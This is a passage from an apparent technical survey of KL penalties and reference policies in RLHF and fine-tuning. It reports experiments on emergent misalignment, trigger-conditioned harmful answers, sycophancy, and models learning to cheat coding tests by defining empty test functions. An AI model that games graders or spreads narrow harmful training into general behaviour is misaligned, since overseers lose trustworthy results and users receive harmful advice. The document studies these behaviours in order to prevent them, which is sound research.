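Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator's questions become rarer over time, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum over infinite time. In their toy example, an imitator with about half a million possible models of the demonstrator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 32,768 time steps it asked about 487 times on average, or on about 4% of the steps when a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit in any of 20 runs. The theorem's bound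 for this example is about 10^50, which is too large to give a useful estimate of the number of questions. The theorem also covers only the imitator acting alone, and a reward-seeking policy might steer into unfamiliar situations more often.

The method has two larger drawbacks. It requires the true demonstrator to be among the models considered, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person, and nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but where mistakes could be catastrophic, they wouldn't rely on one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

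### Replies to Cohen and colleagues

In the forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan stops working once someone wants an AI to do something people can't, because that would need a more direct definition of good and bad. The paper largely concedes this, since it promises only decent superhuman performance without catastrophe.

Another reader doubted that imitation is less reliable than rewards in new situations, since a developer who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend normal behavior to it as well. The reply was that rewards extend further, because people can recognize a won chess game, a safe arrival or a cure for malaria even when they would not have taken the same steps themselves. This seems right for goals that are easy to recognize. It is less clear for advice or writing, where the reward model learned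 from comparisons of ordinary answers and may extrapolate as poorly as the imitator.

A third comment compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, where a tiny change fools a classifier. The commenter suggested checking that a conversation looks normal at several scales, including in a short summary, though nobody in the discussion had tested this. A teacher who never speaks would stand out in a summary, even though each blank turn looks likely given the ones before it.

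### A reference that is too sure of itself

A reference policy can also fail by giving too little probability to actions it hasn't seen. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots that learn by trial and error while a KL penalty keeps them close to a policy fitted to expert demonstrations. For each state, the fitted policy outputs a normal distribution over actions with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. If the robot's current policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

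log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

Suppose the policy and the reference are Gaussians with standard deviations σ and σ₀, where σ is 0.1 and the means differ by 0.5. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is 1.9 nats if σ₀ is 1, 12.5 nats if σ₀ is 0.1 and about 1,300 nats if σ₀ is 0.01. The gradient with respect to the policy's mean also grows in proportion to 1/σ₀².

Neural networks fitted in the usual way produced values of σ₀ close to zero away from the demonstrations. Fitting trains the network to match the expert's actions in recorded states but does not constrain its predictions in other states. The penalty was therefore strongest in unfamiliar states, where the reference's preferred action was often poor. To isolate the effect, Rudner and colleagues fixed a reference mean that achieved 60% of the best possible performance and tried variances of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001.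 As the variance shrank, the penalty and its gradients grew very large, and the robots learned slowly or not at all.

The repair uses a Gaussian process as the reference policy. This is a statistical model whose uncertainty is small near the data and grows with distance from it. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, training with this reference reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 steps, while AWAC, a leading earlier method, needed four times as many.

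Another test on the same task changed only the reference policy's variance and kept its mean fixed. The mean succeeded about 80% of the time. With the Gaussian process's variance, the trained policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With variances from ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, it never exceeded 20%, far worse than the reference itself. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 for the network and ensemble references didn't solve the problem, because a useful variance has to rise in unfamiliar states.

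With 15,000 data points on a simulated running task, training the Gaussian process took 47 seconds per epoch, compared with 12 for a single network. Language models have far more training data, and their tokens don't follow a normal distribution, so neither the repair nor the exact formula applies to them. The general problem might still occur, however. If a reference policy gives a correct but unfamiliar token a probability of one in a billion, a policy that always chooses that token diverges from the reference by about 21 nats there.

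Where demonstrations are missing, Rudner and colleagues want to loosen the anchor, while Cohen and colleagues want the policy to stop and ask for help. They recommend different things because Rudner and colleagues' robots receive the true reward from a simulator and can explore safely, whereas Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is flawed and that mistakes can't be undone.

### Reward coverage and reference coverage

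The right anchor strength for a prompt depends on two kinds of coverage: how well the comparisons support the reward, and how well the demonstrations and other training text support the reference policy.

| | Reference well supported | Reference poorly supported |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward well supported** | Keep an ordinary β | Lower β and let the reward lead |
| **Reward poorly supported** | Raise β | Abstain, ask a person or collect data |

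Both kinds of data are likely to be plentiful for summaries of English news articles. An ordinary β is enough there, since the reward is safe to optimize and the reference policy is also reliable.

Suppose doctors have written thousands of explanations of blood test results, but labelers have compared only a few. The reference policy has learned what a good explanation looks like, and the reward model hasn't. An evidence-weighted penalty makes the most sense in this case.

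The reference policy may have been trained on few examples of an obscure programming language, even though a thorough set of tests can check any program it writes. A strong anchor would then keep the trained policy close to the reference's bad code. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives some support for loosening the anchor when the reward is harder to exploit. A KL penalty made the trained policy much better with an ordinary reward model, but when the reward model was trained to be pessimistic, the policy did better without the penalty, even though it ended far from the reference. However, the experiment changed only the reward model and didn't vary how well the data supported the reference.

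The background section's request to find the notice period in a Hungarian rental contract may lack both kinds of support. Pretraining text shows how Hungarian contracts read but contains few examples of an assistant explaining one correctly.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) shows a similar pattern. Its estimate of how often people prefer a policy's responses converges to the true value if either the preference model or the estimated reference policy is correct, but not necessarily if both are wrong. The parallel is loose because the estimated reference policy counts as "correct" if it matches the reference policy's actual probabilities, even if that policy gives bad answers.

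The shrinkage formula for β(x) contains only the uncertainty and spread of the reward, so it would raise β equally for the blood tests and the Hungarian contract if their comparisons were equally scarce. Developers often collect demonstrations and comparisons from the same kinds of prompts, so prompts with few comparisons may often have few demonstrations too. Pretraining helps because it gives the reference policy a much wider base than the comparisons give the reward model. But a developer should still check the reference policy before raising β(x), for example by having experts review a sample of its answers on prompts with few comparisons.

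### When both are thin

Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer to an unfamiliar prompt 10% of the time, and the reward model is equally likely to score that answer 1 point above or 1 point below the safe one.

| Anchor strength | Harmful answers if the reward is wrong | Harmful answers if the reward is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 45% | 1.5% | 23% |
| β = 5 | 12% | 8% | 10% |
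| Policy equals reference | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A larger β removes the extra harm from the unreliable reward but not the reference policy's own 10%, so strengthening the anchor further won't help if that is too much.

Abstaining may be better than answering, depending on how much harm a bad answer could do. Suppose a good answer is worth 1 and the risk of a harmful one is 10%. If a harmful answer is worth −5, answering is worth 0.4 on average, which is better than the 0 from abstaining. If a harmful answer is worth −20, answering is worth −1.1. The policy should probably attempt a Hungarian poem, since an awkward one does little damage, but a wrong notice period could cause a tenant to lose their home.

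A large β can discourage abstention. If the reference policy declines to answer once in a thousand times, a policy that always declines diverges from it by 6.9 nats. At β = 5, the penalty is about 35 units of reward. Developers would need to exempt abstention from the penalty or have a separate system decide when to abstain. Leaving the decision to the model is risky. According to *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier models almost never abstained when they should have, and that training for reasoning made this worse.

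Agreement between several models isn't a reliable signal either. *Unanimously Wrong* tested medical models that discuss a question over several rounds. The strength of their final agreement barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On one set of medical questions, a correct consensus scored higher than an incorrect one 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. A score based on how the models reached agreement raised this to 70%. A developer who uses several reference models to detect thin coverage should therefore compare their answers before they influence each other.

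Asking a human mentor for help can be safer, but the agent has to keep asking. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply the chances of avoiding disaster at each step, since a single failure may be permanent. An agent that is safe 99.9% of the time at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster for 1,000 steps. They prove that in general, any algorithm that asks ever more rarely is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn by standard methods, both the rate of questions and the extra risk compared with the mentor can go to zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this positive result to settings where actions permanently change what happens next.

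Unlike the pessimistic imitator, the 2024 method doesn't need a prior over possible mentors. It assumes that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Someone would still have to show that this holds for a language model. For example, two rental contracts may look almost identical but have different notice periods because of one clause.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) offers another way to decide when to stop. Its method keeps a list of plausible theories and uses the highest probability of harm under any of them as a cautious estimate. A developer could pass a request to a person whenever that estimate is too high. As with the pessimistic imitator's list of demonstrators, the list has to include the true one.

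During training, the most useful fix is often to collect more data, and demonstrations should usually come before comparisons. If the reference policy gives a good answer 1% of the time, a set of four sampled answers contains a good one only about 4% of the time, so labelers would spend most of their effort ranking bad answers. A few hundred answers written by people who know Hungarian rental law would improve the reference policy directly, and comparisons of its new answers would then make useful training data for the reward model.

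## Prompts that the fine-tuning data do not cover

The RLHF objective averages the reward and the penalty over training prompts only, so even a very high β(x) for Hungarian rental contracts has no effect unless such contracts appear among those prompts. On other prompts, which are often the ones with the least evidence behind the reward, the policy's behavior depends on how the weight changes from fine-tuning generalize.

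### Adding a penalty on outside prompts

A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so fine-tuning can change the policy even on prompts that the data do not cover. If the policy stored its probabilities separately for each prompt, this gap in coverage would be harmless, because training would leave the policy equal to the reference policy on those prompts.

A toy model has two weights, s and a, which both start at zero. The log-odds of a particular response are s + a on the training prompt, s + a/2 on a similar prompt and s on an unrelated one, so its probability starts at 50% on every prompt. On the training prompt, the reward model scores the response 1 point above the alternative. The table shows the response's probability after training.

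| Prompt | Log-odds | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5, plus a penalty on the unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | s + a | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Similar | s + a/2 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Unrelated | s | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The ordinary objective depends only on s + a, so gradient ascent raises both weights equally. Doubling β shrinks the policy's change on every prompt, including the training prompt. A penalty on the unrelated prompt acts only on s. It pushes s back to zero while a grows to compensate, so the policy still learns everything it should on the training prompt. The policy's output on the similar prompt still changes, but by less.

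With D for the training prompts and O for a set of prompts from outside them, the combined objective is

maximize over π: E_(x∼D) [ E_(y∼π) [r(x, y)] − β(x) · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ] − λ · E_(x∼O) [ KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

where λ sets the strength of the outside penalty. In supervised fine-tuning, the log-probability of the training answers replaces the reward and there is usually no β term.

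The shrinkage formula multiplies the reward by a weight w that falls to zero as the evidence disappears. A prompt with w = 0 contributes only its penalty to the objective, as the prompts in O do. An evidence-weighted method would therefore apply an outside penalty to a prompt with no evidence, provided that someone puts the prompt into training.

Lambert describes a related term in InstructGPT's objective that rewarded the policy for giving high probability to pretraining text, in order to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks. This term used data from outside the RLHF prompts, but it pulled the policy toward the text instead of toward the reference policy.

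The outside penalty could also use the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is easier to compute from a fixed set of the reference policy's answers. But like GRPO's estimator, it does much less to discourage responses that are rare under the reference policy.

### How well the divergence on training prompts predicts forgetting

A penalty on prompts outside the training data would be unnecessary if a small divergence on the training prompts reliably kept changes small on other prompts. *RL's Razor* offers some evidence that it does, at least for forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on math, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. GRPO improved the new skill while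 hardly changing the benchmark scores. Supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores, most sharply when the new task was math.

To study the cause, they took a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. A quadratic function of the divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π) on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. For the language models, the figure was 71%. In the small network, the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which RLHF uses, explained 93%, and no measure of change in the weights explained more than 58%.

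Reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, in three different ways with probabilities of 20%, 15% and 5%. Keeping only the correct answers raises these probabilities to 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, a divergence from the original model of log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. This is the smallest divergence possible for a policy that is always correct. If the supervised data contain only the rarest of the three answers, a model that learns to give only that answer diverges by log(1/0.05), or 3 nats.

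Penalizing wrong answers made little difference. A version that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that also used wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose digit labels that minimized the divergence, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) uses a simulation with normal distributions to show that supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the initial policy has a single peak. Reinforcement learning does better when the policy has several peaks, as a language model's probably does.

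The ordinary penalty therefore gives some indirect protection on other prompts. The relationship may extend to safety, since *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as fine-tuned models moved further from their starting point. But 71% leaves much unexplained, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) argues that output divergence alone doesn't fully predict forgetting. It found that reinforcement learning also preserved more of the model's internal circuits. Benchmark averages can also miss a harmful new behavior that leaves the model's skills intact.

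### Keeping a bad behavior narrow

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, may start praising Nazis or giving dangerous advice in unrelated conversations. It is therefore a useful test of how far the effects of training spread. Researchers treat the narrow behavior as the intended task and try to keep the model's other behavior from changing.

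*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested defenses on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The fine-tuning data had 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers in each of four domains. One defense was a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, computed on the training examples. Another added 5% more data, about 270 ordinary prompts with answers from the original model. Training on the reference policy's answers minimizes KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant, so this defense approximates a KL penalty on prompts outside the fine-tuning data.

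The table shows the percentage of answers that were coherent but misaligned, according to GPT-4o-mini.

| Training domain | General questions: no defense | KL on training examples | Original model's answers to outside prompts | Questions in the domain: no defense | KL on training examples | Original model's answers to outside prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 54.1 |
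| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 22.5 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.2 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 17.7 |

Both defenses greatly reduced misalignment on general questions. The KL penalty on training examples also removed between 31% and 62% of the behavior the model was supposed to learn, while the outside prompts removed almost none of it. The toy model had the same pattern. A smaller coefficient wouldn't have solved the problem, because at 0.03 the medical model learned its task fully but still gave misaligned answers to 10% of general questions.

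The penalty did have one advantage over the outside prompts, which was that it led to fewer incoherent answers to general questions. With the penalty, at most 2.3% of these answers were incoherent. With the outside prompts, 12% to 17% were, about as many as with no defense. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Kaczér and colleagues found that a KL penalty similarly hindered learning on harmless tasks when the right answers were very unlike the original model's. They trained models on arithmetic with swapped operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Accuracy reached 30% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning but only 0% or 1% with the penalty. On questions in Faroese, however, the penalty slightly improved accuracy, from 41.6% to 44.6%. With GRPO on grade-school math, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% at β = 0.1 and to 78% at β = 0.3. At β = 1 it fell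 to 61%.

To explain why narrow training spreads, Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that general misalignment takes smaller weight changes than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution. The general change is also smaller in the toy model, where raising s and a by 1 each is a step of length √2, while raising a alone by 2 is a step of length 2. Soligo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty suppressed the general misalignment, but that the misalignment returned after a little further training without the penalty. Developers who continue training a model should therefore keep the outside penalty in place.

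In another experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while applying a true KL penalty on about 300 examples of helpful, harmless conversation from outside the fine-tuning data. The penalty gave a better trade-off between learning the narrow behavior and staying aligned elsewhere than mixing the same examples into the training data, even with extra weight, and it beat more sophisticated methods. This is probably because the answers in these examples didn't come from Qwen3-8B. Mixing them in teaches the model to imitate that dataset, while the penalty uses them only to compare the fine-tuned model with the original. No method removed the trade-off entirely.

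### Anchoring under a different system prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested outside penalties, using the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before the user's request) to distinguish the penalized prompts from the training prompts. They trained models with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and applied the penalty with no system prompt. One set of models learned to mention goblins, and another learned to cheat on coding tests.

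Without a penalty, both habits, cheating and mentioning goblins, spread to nearly all system prompts. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the penalty cut cheating under other system prompts from 69.5% to 10.7% and goblin mentions from 39.4% to 4.5%. Both rates rose slightly under the training prompt. The penalty also protected against the habits under system prompts to which it had not been applied. Training on the original model's answers without a system prompt worked about as well.

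Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona that influences the model's behavior in every context, much like the weight s. They trained 120 models and measured how close each training prompt was to the default persona by comparing the internal activations the two produced. Behaviors learned under prompts further from the default spread less, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3 and 0.59 for Llama 3.1. If this explanation is right, a penalty in the model's default context protects more than a penalty in an unusual context.

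Their reinforcement learning experiment directly compares the two places for a penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems, using a grader that a model could fool by defining its own empty test function. Both penalties had a coefficient of 0.05. "Anti-hack" is a system prompt that forbids cheating.

| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, anti-hack prompt | Cheating, training prompt | Cheating, anti-hack prompt |
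|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 39.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 44.0% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| GRPO, KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.7% | 39.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 44.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Both penalties stopped the cheating, but only the outside one kept most of the accuracy gain. Accuracy varied by up to 6 points between runs, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. The shared coefficient may also have suited one penalty better than the other.

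Surprisingly, the outside penalty also stopped cheating under the training prompt, where the supervised models kept cheating. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can only reinforce a cheat that the policy tries, and that the penalty makes those attempts rarer in every context. Supervised examples teach the cheat directly. If they are right, an outside penalty might also keep a policy from discovering useful new strategies, although it didn't reduce accuracy here.

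### Choosing the outside prompts

In the toy model, a penalty on the unrelated prompt only partly protects the similar prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found the same weakness in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) when they added harmless data to harmful data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answers, matched the original model's, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

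In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless conversations in the training data. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of ordinary questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With a system prompt instruction to answer as a Python string, the rate was 22% with just 20% insecure code. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations afterward didn't remove the effect either. The experiment tested added data, not KL penalties, but a penalty on ordinary conversations would miss the same prompts. The set of outside prompts should include hybrids, such as everyday questions in the format of the training data.

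*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used the original model's internal activations to measure how far 822 real user prompts were from the training data. In all twelve settings, misalignment weakened as that distance grew. A developer can measure the distance before training, then choose more of the prompts outside the fine-tuning data from the region near it, where unwanted changes are likely to be largest.

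But nearby prompts are also where developers most want improvements to carry over. In one experiment, researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In the training data, the user either asked for the answer or proposed a correct one, which the model confirmed. The model also got better at finding remainders, which the data never mentioned. However, it also learned to agree with users who were wrong about math and, to a lesser extent, about capital cities and medicine. Only examples of correcting users about divisors, not about capital cities, stopped it from agreeing with wrong answers about divisors.

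A KL penalty on all math prompts might have prevented the agreement, but it would also have held back the improvement on remainders, because it penalizes good and bad changes alike. Similarly, InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in languages that were rare in its data. A strong outside penalty on Hungarian prompts could have blocked this, and would also have preserved any faults in the reference policy's Hungarian answers.

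The evidence estimates described earlier could help with this choice. If, according to a Bayesian last layer, comparisons in English provide a lot of information about the reward on a Hungarian prompt, the developer can train on that prompt with a moderately shrunk reward. If almost no comparisons are relevant, the prompt belongs in O. When the training is meant to change the behavior and the developer has a trustworthy example of the new behavior, that example is more useful than either option.

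### How many prompts are needed

A few hundred prompts can suppress common side effects. When Kaczér and colleagues mixed ordinary examples from an existing dataset into the harmful legal data, misalignment on general questions fell from 25.3% to 12.4% with about 54 examples and to 2.3% with 270. With 1,080 examples it was 0.7%, but a third of the answers were incoherent.

Kaczér and colleagues also got better results by choosing examples whose answers were much less likely under deliberately misaligned models than under the original model, and leaving out refusals. With 270 of these examples, misalignment fell by an average of 94% across the four domains, and the models still learned their narrow tasks. The larger 32-billion-parameter model needed more examples. After medical training, 7.9% of its general answers were misaligned with 5% added data, compared with 35.4% without any.

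Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) found that more data brought quickly diminishing returns in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of tasks such as simplifying text or writing headlines. Some runs used a KL penalty on the task data, some added passages of ordinary web text, and some did both. The table shows the average points lost on six general benchmarks.

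| Web passages per task example | No KL penalty | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 2.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The first 1,000 passages provided nearly all the benefit. With those passages and β = 0.001, the models improved on their new tasks as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. With β = 0.01, they forgot nothing but improved only about 60% as much. Riemer and colleagues also tried text that the models had generated themselves, but it was too repetitive to help much, so variety seems to matter more than quantity.

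A toy experiment with Gemma shows the same effect. The model learned to assign colors to points on a plane by a rule that applied to trigger words from seven categories. Researchers then reversed the rule for words about positive emotions, and accuracy in every other category fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category preserved accuracy for that word but for little else. Adding examples with five words from the category preserved accuracy for more of the category, and also helped somewhat in categories with no added examples.

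Results from only a few examples can be misleading, however. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of aligned examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once. Much of this effect came from differences in response length, and when the researchers removed those differences, the misalignment could return with further training.

Covering rare triggers requires many more prompts or deliberately chosen ones. If a trigger appears in 1% of user prompts, a random set of 300 has a 5% chance of missing it. If it appears in 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Even if the set contains the trigger, an average penalty may not protect it, since the average divergence over 300 prompts can be 0.01 nats while the divergence on one of them is 3 nats. Developers should therefore keep some kinds of outside prompt out of training and check the divergence on each kind separately.
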